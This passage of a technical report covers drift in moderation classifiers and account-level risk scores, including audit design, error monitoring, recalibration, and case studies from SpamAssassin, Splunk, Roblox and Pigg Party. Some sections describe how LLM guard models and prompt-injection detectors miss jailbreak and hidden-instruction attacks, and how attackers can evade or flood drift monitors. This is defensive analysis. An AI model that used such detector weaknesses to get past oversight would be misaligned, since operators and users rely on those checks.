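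Sahoo and colleagues also simulated two kinds of change for which a setting of 0.02 does mean 1 or 2 degrees, and report that the classifier failed under both at the largest settings. The failure is hard to explain for one of them, which adds the same small vector to every embedding. This moves all scores of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount, so their order should hardly change, and neither should the AUROC, which depends only on that order.

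The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how closely random noise resembles a real update. Noise moves every text independently, whereas a real update probably moves similar texts in similar ways. The paper also reports that toxic and harmless comments were about 20% harder to separate in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the difference may have come from their size.

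The practical advice does not depend on these numbers. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every model update. At the very least, an operator can test the old classifier on the new embeddings before launch, using messages that people have already labelled. This test gives no warning of drift that comes from users, because their new wording is not in the old messages.

### How many labels does an audit need?

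To measure missed abuse, people have to label some messages that the classifier did not flag. An audit sample supplies these by selecting messages with a known random rule, whether or not they were flagged.

Labels from flagged accounts alone would be misleading. In the running example, the average ratio per message among flagged abusive accounts falls from 0.137 before the rewording to 0.097 after it, a drop of 0.04, while the true drop among all abusive accounts is 0.10. The accounts with the largest drops are no longer flagged, so the operator underestimates the drift. Labeling more flagged accounts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

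Suppose the operator knows the old average exactly and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.10, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The number of labelled abusive messages it needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d² = 7.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers have to label about 196,000 random messages to find 196 abusive ones, which would take a team labeling 500 a day more than a year. Without any labels, the operator could only test the average of all messages, which falls by 0.0001, and would need about 196 million messages. Even then, the operator could not tell whether the fall came from abusive messages or from an equally small change among harmless users.

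Reviewers could label whole accounts instead, since one decision covers 100 messages. If the messages were independent, about 2,000 random accounts, including about two abusive ones, would be enough. But with the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, 100 messages from one account give only as much information as 17 independent ones, so the operator has to review about 12,000 accounts to find the roughly 12 abusive ones it needs.

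### Sampling suspicious accounts more often

An operator can reduce the work by drawing more messages from accounts where abuse is more likely. Each labelled message then has to count in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated average = Σ(ℓᵢ ÷ pᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ pᵢ)

The sums cover the messages that reviewers labelled as abusive, ℓᵢ is the log-likelihood ratio of message i, and pᵢ is the probability that the operator would select it. A message with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection stands for 1,000 messages. This weighting keeps the suspicious accounts from dominating the average.

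In the running example, account totals are a much better guide to where to look than the scores of single messages. After the rewording, abusive accounts have an average total of 2.5 and harmless ones −12.5. Suppose the operator divides the accounts at a total of −5 and labels the same number of messages from each group:

| Account total | Accounts | Abusive accounts | Messages labelled | Chance of selection | Abusive messages found |
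|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above −5 | 67,670 | 933 | 24,600 | 1 in 275 | about 339 |
| −5 or below | 932,330 | 67 | 24,600 | 1 in 3,790 | about 2 |

These 49,200 labels give the same precision as 196,000 random ones, so the team would need a little over three months instead of more than a year. The operator has to find more than 196 abusive messages because unequal weights make an average less precise.

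The table also shows that this design is weak in the lower group, where reviewers will find only about two abusive messages, each counting almost 14 times as much as one from the upper group. They might easily find none, and the estimate would then cover only abusive accounts that still look somewhat suspicious. The design would need more labels than calculated if the rewording pushed most abusive accounts' totals below −5. The dividing line of −5 works well here because the distributions are known, but a real operator would have to guess.

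### Checking without piling up false alarms

An operator who audits continuously will want to look at the results before the sample is complete. Suppose the operator adds a batch of labels each week and tests all the labels so far, with a 5% false alarm rate for each test. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third, and if the tests continue forever, a false alarm is certain. Dividing the 5% among all the planned tests makes each test very strict and ignores the fact that each week's test uses mostly the same labels as the previous week's.

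Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, offer a rule that an operator can check after every label. It raises an alarm when:

Lₜ > U + ε

U is an upper bound on the classifier's error rate at launch, which the operator estimates from labelled data. Lₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate from launch until time t, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. An ordinary lower bound is reliable at one moment chosen in advance. Lₜ is somewhat more cautious, which keeps the chance that it ever exceeds the true average below a fixed limit. As a result, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen value δ, however often the operator looks. The guarantee holds however the messages change over time, provided that the labelled ones are independent draws from the traffic.

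Unlike a KS monitor, the rule does not respond to harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave altered images of handwritten digits to a classifier trained on clean ones. Only shifting and distorting the position of the digits consistently raised an alarm, though a person may see this as the mildest alteration. An input monitor would have reacted to the other alterations as well.

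The operator still has to choose the right error rate to monitor. In the running example, the share of all accounts that the operator gets wrong rises from 0.018% to 0.086% after the rewording, so a tolerance of one percentage point would never lead to an alarm. The rate to monitor is the share of abusive accounts that the operator misses, which rises from 13% to 81%. Only labelled abusive accounts provide evidence about that rate. The rule prevents false alarms caused by frequent checking, but these labels are still rare.

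A long good record can also delay the alarm because Lₜ refers to the average since launch. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the average share of missed accounts passes the limit only after the operator has collected about 17% more labels than it had before the rewording. Uncertainty in the bounds adds to the delay. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does, a remedy similar to CUSUM. But the original guarantee then no longer holds. If each test has a 5% false alarm probability, the theory guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 steps apart on average.

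### Using a model's labels as well

Since human labels are scarce, a second model could label the remaining messages. Its mistakes would bias the error rate, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, correct for them with the human labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

error rate = error rate on the other messages, according to the model's labels + average of (error by the human label − error by the model's label) on the messages that people labelled

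If the model's labels make the classifier look better than it is, the second part of the estimate is positive and corrects the error, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is poor. With a good model, the estimate also varies less, so the lower bound can reach the alarm threshold sooner. The method keeps the same kind of guarantee against false alarms.

The gains in the experiments were modest. At each step, the monitor received one item with a true label and 15 without. When a language model began to get harder questions, its average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which uses only the true labels. With images, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the older method.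 Using GPT-4.1, a better labelling model, brought the new method's alarm for the language model forward to about step 450.

Zhang and colleagues allowed a false alarm probability of 25% in these tests, which is higher than many operators would accept. A stricter limit would have delayed all the alarms. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm in the image test. Such methods also rely on assumptions about the model's calibration or error rates that are hard to check. They are especially risky under adversarial drift, because wording that fools the classifier may also fool the labelling model.

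### Audits that attackers cannot steer

Attackers can target the monitors themselves. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) shows that texts can provoke false alarms until people stop trusting the monitor. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines malware that avoids both the classifier and the drift detector that selects files for human review. The remedy is to draw part of the audit sample at random, regardless of score or alarms. Rewording a message to change its score then doesn't affect its chance of being selected for that part of the sample.

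The random part also protects the estimate from the operator's own mistakes. If the operator never reviews accounts below some total, weighting cannot correct for the missing reviews.

Random selection doesn't help if the reviewers don't recognise the harm. A reviewer who does not know that an abusive forum uses the name of a fruit as an insult will label its posts harmless, and the classifier will then appear to be working well in the audit. Operators can reduce this risk by giving reviewers the surrounding conversation or, for jailbreaks, by adding a test of what a prompt does to a model, like the one Piet and colleagues built.

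## What can recalibration restore?

Once an audit has supplied some labels, the easiest repair is recalibration, which converts a classifier's scores into correct probabilities without retraining the classifier. It can do the same for a cumulative score that has drifted, but it can't recover evidence that rewording has removed from the messages.

### Four ways to correct a score

Let z be the log-odds of a score s, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). Platt scaling, named after John Platt, who proposed it in 1999, stretches and shifts the log-odds:

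corrected log-odds = a × z + b

The operator chooses the values of a and b that make the corrected probabilities best fit a set of labelled messages. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) suggests using labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on, to avoid overfitting. Platt also softened the labels, as *Better Boosting with Bandits for Online Learning* (2020) explains. If there are N harmful examples, each is labelled (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2) instead of 1, so if there are eight, each is labelled 0.9. This stops a small sample from producing extreme probabilities.

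Temperature scaling uses a single number T:

corrected log-odds = z ÷ T

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's logits by a single number, T, which can be estimated from few labelled examples. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5 but never across it, so no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 changes.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of harm. The operator sorts the labelled messages by score and solves:

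minimise Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)², subject to p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ

Here yᵢ is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one, and pᵢ is the corrected probability. If 6 of 100 messages with scores near 0.3 are harmful but only 4 of 100 with scores near 0.4, both groups get a corrected probability of 5%. The method can fit any rising curve, but it needs many more labels because each step of the curve depends on the few messages in it. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* recommends Platt scaling for small datasets. Isotonic regression is also risky for cumulative scores. A step with no harmful examples gets a probability of 0 and log-odds of minus infinity, so one such message would clear an account forever.

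If only the prevalence has changed, from π to π′, the correction is a constant:

corrected log-odds = z − ln(π ÷ (1 − π)) + ln(π′ ÷ (1 − π′))

When the share of spam falls from 2% to 0.2%, an email that used to score 0.8 should score 0.28. The operator needs labels only to estimate the new prevalence. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* made this kind of correction to a model that predicts a heart complication of Kawasaki disease, because 2.4% of patients had the complication in one hospital's data and 9.7% in the other's.

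A sum of log-likelihood ratios does not include prevalence, so this correction changes only the sum's starting value or, equivalently, the threshold. The correction does harm if the operator misjudges the cause of the drift. In the running example, rewording reduced the number of flagged accounts from 920 to 241, the same drop that would occur if the number of abusive accounts fell from 1,000 to 218. An operator who corrected for that supposed fall would raise the threshold from 6.91 to 8.43 and find only 118 of the 1,000 abusive accounts instead of 189.

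### The million accounts after correction

Suppose an audit reveals the true cause: the average ratio of abusive messages has fallen from 0.125 to 0.025, while harmless messages still average −0.125. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct ratio for a message with the old ratio ℓ is then the gap between the averages, divided by the variance and multiplied by the distance from ℓ to their midpoint:

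(0.15 ÷ 0.25) × (ℓ + 0.05) = 0.6 × ℓ + 0.03

This is Platt scaling with a = 0.6 and b = 0.03. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.67 would multiply each score by 0.6 but not add 0.03, so the total would be 3 too low after 100 messages.

Over 100 messages, the corrected total is 3 plus 0.6 times the old total. An account with an old total of 0 seemed to have a 0.1% chance of being abusive, but the true chance is now 2%. At an old total of 12, the chance seemed to be 99.4% but is now 96%. With the correction, the operator can again read the true probabilities directly from the totals.

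However, detection hardly improves. The corrected totals average 4.5 for abusive accounts and −4.5 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 3, so the operator finds 211 abusive accounts instead of 189. Because every account has sent 100 messages, the correction does not change the ranking of the accounts and has the same effect as lowering the threshold for the old totals from 6.91 to 6.51.

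The table also includes the new slang among harmless users, which raised each of their ratios by 0.05.

| Drift | Correct ratio | Abusive accounts found, before and after correction | Harmless accounts flagged, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages 0.10 lower | 0.6 × ℓ + 0.03 | 189 → 211 | 52 → 72 |
| Harmless messages 0.05 higher | 0.8 × ℓ − 0.02 | 868 → 608 | 1,980 → 97 |
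| Both | 0.4 × ℓ + 0.01 | 189 → 7 | 1,980 → 4 |

Recalibration is most useful against the slang, where it removes 95% of the false flags, although the operator also finds fewer abusive accounts. With both kinds of drift, 100 messages rarely contain enough evidence to make abuse more likely than not, so the operator flags almost nobody. With the uncorrected score, the operator would have flagged 2,169 accounts, 91% of them wrongly.

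Recalibration also makes better use of additional messages. The table shows the effect of the rewording alone.

| Messages per account | Abusive accounts found, old scores | Abusive accounts found, corrected scores | Harmless accounts flagged, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 189 | 211 | 72 |
| 200 | 394 | 689 | 89 |
| 278 | 502 | 869 | 52 |

With the correction, the operator needs about 278 messages to match its original performance, compared with nearly 1,000 without it. The gap between the two averages has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.15. The number of messages needed grows with the square of the ratio of the old gap to the new one, so the original 100 messages become 100 × (0.25 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 278.

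The operator has to retrain the classifier or add a new signal to find 87% of abusive accounts within 100 messages again. A signal independent of the wording, such as the timing of messages, would be enough if its log-likelihood ratio averaged 0.08 for abusive accounts and −0.08 for harmless ones. It would bring the average evidence per message from the corrected ±0.045 back to ±0.125.

These figures assume that the operator knows the new averages exactly. With 196 labelled abusive messages, the estimate of their average would typically be off by about 0.036. Depending on the direction of the error, the operator would find 122 abusive accounts and flag 16 harmless ones, or find 237 and flag about 100.

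### Guard models in 2024

Many chatbot services use guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 public benchmarks. All nine could classify answers, and six could also classify prompts. Most were overconfident. Llama Guard and WildGuard, for instance, usually gave their labels a probability above 90%.

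The six guards had an average expected calibration error of 21% on ordinary prompts and 51% on jailbreak prompts. This comparison exaggerates the effect of jailbreaks, because the jailbreaks came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the guards' average error was already 37% on HarmBench requests without jailbreaks. For the first version of Llama Guard, the error was 68% without jailbreaks and 69% with them.

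Liu, Huang and colleagues then tried correcting the scores with temperature scaling, contextual calibration and batch calibration. Contextual calibration measures a guard's bias on an input with no content and removes that bias from its scores. Llama Guard 2, for example, gave a prompt consisting of a single space a 99% probability of being safe. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the average score of many unlabelled messages. The table gives the average calibration error in percent, recalculated from the results for each guard because some of the paper's printed averages do not match them.

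| Correction | Ordinary prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Ordinary answers | Answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 50.8 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5 | 49.1 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5 | 43.9 | 26.4 | 24.6 |
| Batch calibration | 25.7 | 54.2 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

None of these methods came close to solving the problem. Temperature scaling did little, partly because the researchers fitted each guard's temperature on one small benchmark and used it for all the others. This reduced the average error of the three Llama Guard versions only from 25% to 24%. Fitting the temperature on 100 labelled examples from the same source as the test prompts reduced the error to 19%.

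Batch calibration can increase a classifier's error because it adjusts scores as if safe and unsafe messages were about equally common. On a benchmark that contains only harmful prompts, it raised WildGuard's error from 4% to 25%. Real traffic is nearly all harmless, so the same assumption would be wrong in the other direction.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies report much larger gains from temperature scaling when the labels match the messages. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guards on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. The guards had an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general models. Hu then fitted one temperature for each general model on half of the items, which cut the error on the other half to between about a third and a sixth of its original value. The fitted temperatures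 ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models had been very overconfident.

The correction changed no verdicts, so Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of harmless items. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found the same with a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that an AI model reads. Temperature scaling halved the calibration error, but the detector still flagged 38% of harmless texts that resembled attacks. Platt scaling could reduce such a rate because its constant moves the threshold, though the detector would then miss more attacks.

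Matching labels are hardest to get when the input takes a new form. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested six public guards on the logs of AI agents and on cases where the guard had to apply a policy written by the user. Every guard had an error above 30 percentage points on at least one of three benchmarks. One small guard had errors of only 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and answers, but 40 to 49 points on these.

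Pham and colleagues then trained that guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. Without calibration, the retrained guard had an average error of 30 points on the new benchmarks. A temperature fitted on their own examples reduced the error to 18, and contextual calibration reduced it to 15. It fell to 8 when they penalised the guard during training for being more confident about one version of a case than its answers to the other versions justified. *UniGuard* did not test deliberate evasion, but *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that training guards to give paraphrases consistent scores improved calibration at least as much as temperature scaling.

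The guard that ranks messages best may not be the best choice for a cumulative score. In tests reported in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3Guard ranked messages best but had a calibration error of 0.138. The paper's own guard ranked them slightly worse but had an error of 0.088. It estimates how probable a text is if it is safe and if it is unsafe, then takes the difference of the logarithms. This difference approximates the log-likelihood ratio, which is the quantity an operator needs to add up.

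Guards that reason before they answer can be even harder to use. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were practically 0 or 1. If scores are added up as log-odds, one such score could outweigh a hundred others. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature makes the scores less extreme but cannot restore differences between messages that all scored 1.

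Some alarming calibration figures measure missed attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that a prompt-injection detector had a calibration error of 0.06 on all texts but 0.91 on attacks alone. The second figure is the average distance between the attacks' scores and 1, which can be large even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Filter C in the first section gave every email a score of 0.35, which was correct on average, but its error on spam alone would be 0.65.

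Biswas's comparison of two other detectors is more useful. Biswas tested both on attacks that hid an instruction inside an ordinary document, with each detector's threshold set in advance to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in another dataset. A general language model used as a detector missed 80% of the attacks, but its AUROC was still 0.91, so a lower threshold or a recalibrated score could recover most of them. ProtectAI-v2 missed 69%, and its AUROC had fallen to 0.42. Its scores ranked these attacks slightly below harmless documents, which no recalibration that preserves the ranking can fix.

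### Why recalibration often suffices in medicine

Hospitals have tracked how risk models perform over time for longer than most online services have. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes work by Davis and colleagues, who built models of kidney injury from the records of patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and followed the models' accuracy until 2012. Discrimination stayed at an AUROC of about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became rarer. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted further. In a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when the true rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% at the end, when the true rate was 2.8%.

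If a model's ranking of cases survives, refitting the model adds little beyond recalibration. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* compared the two approaches on a model of complications after lung surgery, using data from a single group of Chinese patients. Changing the model's constant moved the AUROC from 0.694 to 0.695, and also rescaling its coefficients left it at 0.695. Re-estimating all the coefficients raised it to 0.703, a gain well within the margin of error. All three updated versions were adequately calibrated.

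Oddly, opening the chest raises the predicted risk in the original model but lowers it in the refitted one. The reversal may be a chance pattern in the new data, and *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* gives overfitting to small new datasets as a reason hospitals rarely choose a full refit.

Recalibration will probably work less well against adversarial drift than it does for clinical risk scores. People who evade a text classifier change the features it uses to rank messages, whereas signs of illness keep most of their predictive value from year to year because patients do not alter them to avoid a high score.

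### Recalibrating after every label

A correction that the operator fits once will go out of date. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events, even if an opponent who knows the forecasting method chooses the sequence. The forecaster has to randomise, because otherwise the opponent could work out each forecast in advance and make the event happen exactly when the forecast was below 50%. A forecaster who picks at random between 49% and 51% defeats this plan, because the opponent has to decide before seeing the pick.

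Calibration on any sequence is a weaker achievement than it sounds. In a stable stream, an operator could satisfy it by giving every message a score equal to the prevalence, which would be useless for finding abuse. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, therefore start from a classifier's own scores. Their method corrects each score with the current values of a and b, then adjusts both values slightly when the true label arrives. It has the following guarantee for any sequence of scores and labels:

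average loss of the online method − average loss of the best fixed a and b → 0

The loss is −ln of the probability that the method assigned to the correct label. The best fixed values are those that an operator could have chosen only after seeing every label. To guarantee calibration too, Gupta and Ramdas add a second step that groups similar corrected scores and adjusts them according to how often earlier messages in the group were harmful. In their experiments, the uncorrected model and Platt scaling fitted only once did worst by a clear margin.

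The guarantee covers only the stream of labelled messages. An operator who labels a random sample can apply the correction to the rest of the traffic, but attackers may change their wording faster than labels arrive. Online recalibration also shares the main limit of ordinary Platt scaling, which is that no choice of a and b can separate messages with the same classifier score.

Ratios can also be right on average and seriously wrong for one group of users. Suppose 1% of the harmless accounts in the running example belong to nurses, whose questions about overdoses raise each of their ratios by 0.10. Everybody else's ratios are about 0.001 too low, so the average over all harmless messages is exactly right. After 100 messages, the operator flags about 299 of the 9,990 nurses and 47 of the other 989,010 harmless users, so nurses receive 86% of the false flags.

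Recalibration led to a similar trade-off in medicine. *The Kidney Failure Risk Equation for prediction of end stage renal disease* reports that recalibrating an equation that predicts kidney failure improved its predictions for low-risk patients in Britain but made them somewhat too low for high-risk ones. An operator can fit a separate correction for each group, but must know which groups to look for and collect enough labels from each.

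### Scores from before the change

A cumulative score may include scores that the operator gave to messages months ago, using an older correction or classifier. Retraining can change the scale of the scores even if the new version is better. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the calibration of language models' confidence scores can change significantly after fine-tuning.

Suppose the operator replaces its classifier after every account has sent 50 messages, and each account then sends 50 more. The new version separates abusive from harmless messages as well as the old one did before any drift. The table shows what happens if the operator adds the new scores to the stored totals without converting them to the same scale.

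| Scores from the new version | Abusive accounts found | Harmless accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| On the correct scale | 868 | 52 |
| Each 0.10 too high | 983 | 1,980 |
| Each 0.10 too low | 547 | fewer than 1 |
| Each twice as large as it should be | 933 | 586 |

A different threshold would not solve the problem in a real service, because accounts differ in how many of their messages the new version has scored.

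The most thorough remedy is to rescore the old messages with the new classifier. This puts all scores on one scale and may uncover abuse that the old version missed. Rescoring should work reasonably well on older wording, since the comment classifiers of Justen and colleagues lost little or no performance on earlier comments. But the operator must have kept the texts, which takes storage and may conflict with privacy rules. The operator also has to be careful with old messages used for retraining, because a classifier tends to be overconfident about examples it was trained on.

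An operator that no longer has the texts can convert the old scores. With Platt scaling it doesn't even need the individual scores, because the correction is a straight line:

corrected total = a × old total + b × number of messages

It is therefore enough to store one total and one message count per account for each version of the classifier. Isotonic regression doesn't allow this shortcut because its correction is not a straight line.

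The operator must also know which messages a correction applies to. In the running example, the formula 0.6 × ℓ + 0.03 is right only for messages sent after the rewording. If the operator applied it to 50 earlier messages from an account, the total for those messages would rise from −6.25 to −2.25 for an average harmless account and fall from 6.25 to 5.25 for an average abusive one, discarding valid evidence in both cases. Keeping a separate total for each month would limit this mistake, though a gradual change in wording has no exact starting date.

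Letting old scores expire requires no conversion, but it is slow for people who write little. With a window of 100 messages, the total for a user who sends ten a month would mix old and new scores for ten months. Resetting all totals to zero removes the old scores immediately, but it also erases the totals that abusive accounts have built up.

An operator can work out how the two versions' scales relate without labels by running both on the same messages for a few weeks. But if the old scores were wrong, matching the new ones to them carries the error over, so the operator still needs labelled messages to check the result.

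## How have cumulative scores been checked in real services?

Operators publish much less about their cumulative scores than researchers publish about classifying single messages. To judge a cumulative score, an outsider would need to know whether the operator compares it with users' later behavior, whether the operator repeats that comparison as messages change, and how many harmless users the score flags. No published case covers all three. The most thorough public checks are of a spam filter that calculates a separate total for each email.

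### SpamAssassin's nightly weights

Apache SpamAssassin adds up points for every rule that an email matches. An older version of the *SpamAssassin score file* gives 2.6 points to an email that begins "Dear friend" and 3.2 to one that mentions millions of dollars. An email that does both scores 5.8, which exceeds the default threshold of 5.0. If it has passed only through mail servers the recipient trusts, it loses a point and falls below the threshold, to 4.8. The developers chose the weights to produce about one false positive in 2,500 harmless emails.

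These weights go out of date. According to Apache SpamAssassin's wiki, the complaint that rules lost effectiveness too quickly led the developers to distribute rules separately from new versions of the software. Refitting the weights stayed slow for longer. According to *NOTICE*, a 2009 mailing-list post, refitting seemed to happen only once every two years, and the mail of about a dozen people determined the weights for everyone.

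The Apache SpamAssassin project now refits weights every night. Its *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* explains that volunteers sort their own mail into spam and harmless mail, and a script runs the latest rules on it. The script uploads only a list of the rules each email matched, so the emails stay private. The nightly refit seems to cover only rules added since the last full refit, so older rules may keep the same weights for much longer.

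A refit can fail if there is too little harmless mail. In *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix*, Hardin describes a run on 11 April 2026 that had 66,682 harmless emails instead of the required 100,000. The script stopped before calculating either of its two sets of weights, so users received no rule update, not even corrections of known mistakes. Hardin expected the system to recover within a week and proposed keeping the old weights for whichever set fails.

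If one in 2,500 harmless emails were wrongly flagged, a collection of 100,000 would produce about 40 false positives, and one of 66,682 would produce about 27. These counts would typically vary by 16% and 19% by chance, so weights fitted to the smaller collection would have been only slightly less precise. The number of contributors probably matters more, because emails from one mailbox resemble each other. Hardin blames the shortage on a scheduling problem that seems to have affected only one contributor.

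After a full refit, SpamAssassin's developers compare error rates on the mail used for fitting with those on separate mail. Apache SpamAssassin's *Running the GA to generate scores* recommends that the two agree to within a few tenths of a percentage point. This is a loose standard for false positives, since the target is one in 2,500, or 0.04%, and the rate could be eight times as high on the separate mail and still pass. Both sets of mail come from the same volunteers and period, so the comparison can reveal overfitting but not drift.

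According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, the project published its results with each version of the software, in a file giving the number of emails used and how often each rule matched. At the time, about 15 people supplied roughly a million hand-sorted emails, and the project largely trusted them to sort correctly.

### Points for suspicious events at work

Splunk sells software that companies use to watch their own networks for intruders and dishonest employees. Its risk-based alerting keeps a cumulative score for each user and computer. A rule that detects a suspicious event, such as an unusual login, adds points to the score, and an analyst receives an alert if the total exceeds 100 within 24 hours. In one of Splunk's examples, a computer reaches 115 points from five events worth 10, 25, 15, 30 and 35 points, none of which would have caused an alert alone.

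Most of the events come from network and system logs, so an intruder cannot avoid points by rewording a message. Because intruders can still spread their activity over several days, a second standard rule covers seven days and counts the different kinds of attack step among the events, regardless of their points.

Splunk's staff choose the points by judgment instead of fitting them to data. In its guide for customers, Splunk multiplies an event's estimated impact (how much damage it would indicate) by the estimated confidence (how reliable the detection is). An impact of 80% and a confidence of 70% give 56 points, so two such events in a day are enough for an alert. Splunk tells customers not to worry too much about the initial numbers and to adjust them as they see which events are common in their network. It also advises lowering the points for a detection that fires often. Otherwise, a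 software update that made every computer trigger a 10-point rule eleven times a day would push them all over the threshold.

These adjustments have no fixed schedule. Customers can also change the threshold, and Splunk's documentation suggests 200 as an alternative. Two companies using the same product may therefore have scores with quite different error rates.

To check outcomes, the guide has the customer calculate, for each existing alert, what share of cases over the past three months turned out not to be incidents. If analysts took no action in at least 80% of cases, the guide recommends that the alert only add points to a total. This check uses analysts' real decisions, but it cannot reveal intruders who never caused an alert.

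Splunk claims that customers who switch to risk-based alerting get 50% to 90% fewer alerts. It also quotes an unnamed customer whose "true positive rate", apparently the share of alerts that were correct, rose from 40% to 90% in under two months. Together, these claims do not show that detection improved. A team that used to get 100 alerts a week, 40 of them correct, might now get 10, with 9 correct. It might be missing most of the real incidents, or each new alert might combine several old ones about the same incident. Splunk gives no figures that would distinguish these possibilities.

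### Roblox's search for rare messages

Roblox has used a system called Sentinel to look for signs of child grooming since late 2024. Sentinel compares each chat message with examples from ordinary conversations and examples from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children. The second set held only about 13,000 examples when Roblox described the system in August 2025. A message's score is its similarity to the harmful examples divided by its similarity to the ordinary ones (InfoQ, 2025).

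Sentinel measures the skewness of these scores instead of adding them up. The skewness is positive if a few of a user's messages score far above the rest. Roblox chose this measure to catch offenders who hide suspicious messages among harmless ones, and to avoid penalising people who chat a lot.

Skewness has an advantage under drift because it stays the same if new slang raises all of a user's scores by the same amount, whereas a sum would keep growing. But ranking users by skewness alone can make those who send mostly suspicious messages look the safest. Suppose every message scores either 0.1 or 0.6. A user with one high score in ten messages has a skewness of 2.7, a user with five has zero, and a user with nine has −2.7. Roblox probably avoids this mistake, since it also flags users whose messages strongly resemble the harmful examples overall.

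Roblox says that skewness protects active users from false alarms. This is true if the share of suspicious messages stays the same, but in the simplified example, one high score among 100 messages gives a skewness of 9.8, compared with 2.7 for one among ten. Ordinary variation in the harmless scores would reduce this difference in real chats, but an active user with one falsely high score could still look more suspicious than a less active user with one.

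Trained analysts, many of them former investigators, review flagged users and decide whether to report a case to the authorities. Their decisions supply new examples for the two collections. Roblox describes this updating as continuous but gives no schedule. If offenders change their approach so much that they get low scores, Sentinel won't flag them for the analysts, and examples of the new approach will have to come from other sources.

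In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this proactive approach. These figures show that the system finds cases experts consider serious, often before anybody has complained, but not how many cases it misses.

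Roblox could use the other 65% of cases to estimate how often Sentinel overlooked a case that later came to light. It would need to check what scores those users had before somebody reported them. It has not published such a comparison.

Roblox has also not published a false positive rate for Sentinel. According to Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025), the documentation of the open-source version, the system accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases. More than 111 million people use Roblox every day. If Sentinel wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them, analysts would have to review about 1,100 harmless users a day, nearly as many as the reports it contributed to in six months. The true number could be much higher or lower.

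ROOST explains that version 2.0 of Sentinel includes tools for testing it on a platform's own labelled messages, so other platforms can now measure its errors themselves. Their results might not apply to Roblox, which has its own examples and thresholds.

### A game that scores behaviour

The most informative test of an account score comes from Pigg Party, a Japanese app in which people chat through avatars. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) describes a field trial that the app's operator ran with the researchers from February to June 2022. The system estimates which players are likely to break the rules on sexual grooming, for example by asking for photographs or a meeting, and which are likely to become targets.

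The model uses two weeks of social behaviour, such as who messages whom, who visits whose virtual room, and who follows or likes whom, but does not read the messages themselves. Takano and colleagues argue that predators can avoid explicit language but can't easily hide the behaviour that grooming requires, since they still have to find children and build relationships with them. The model also leaves out message text because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communication and strictly limits the analysis of private messages.

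The argument is plausible because predators can easily reword their messages, but contacting fewer children gives them fewer chances to do harm, much as a phishing email has to keep its link to work. However, the trial did not test evasion. Predators who knew how the model worked might, for instance, send friend requests to many adults to make their contacts look ordinary.

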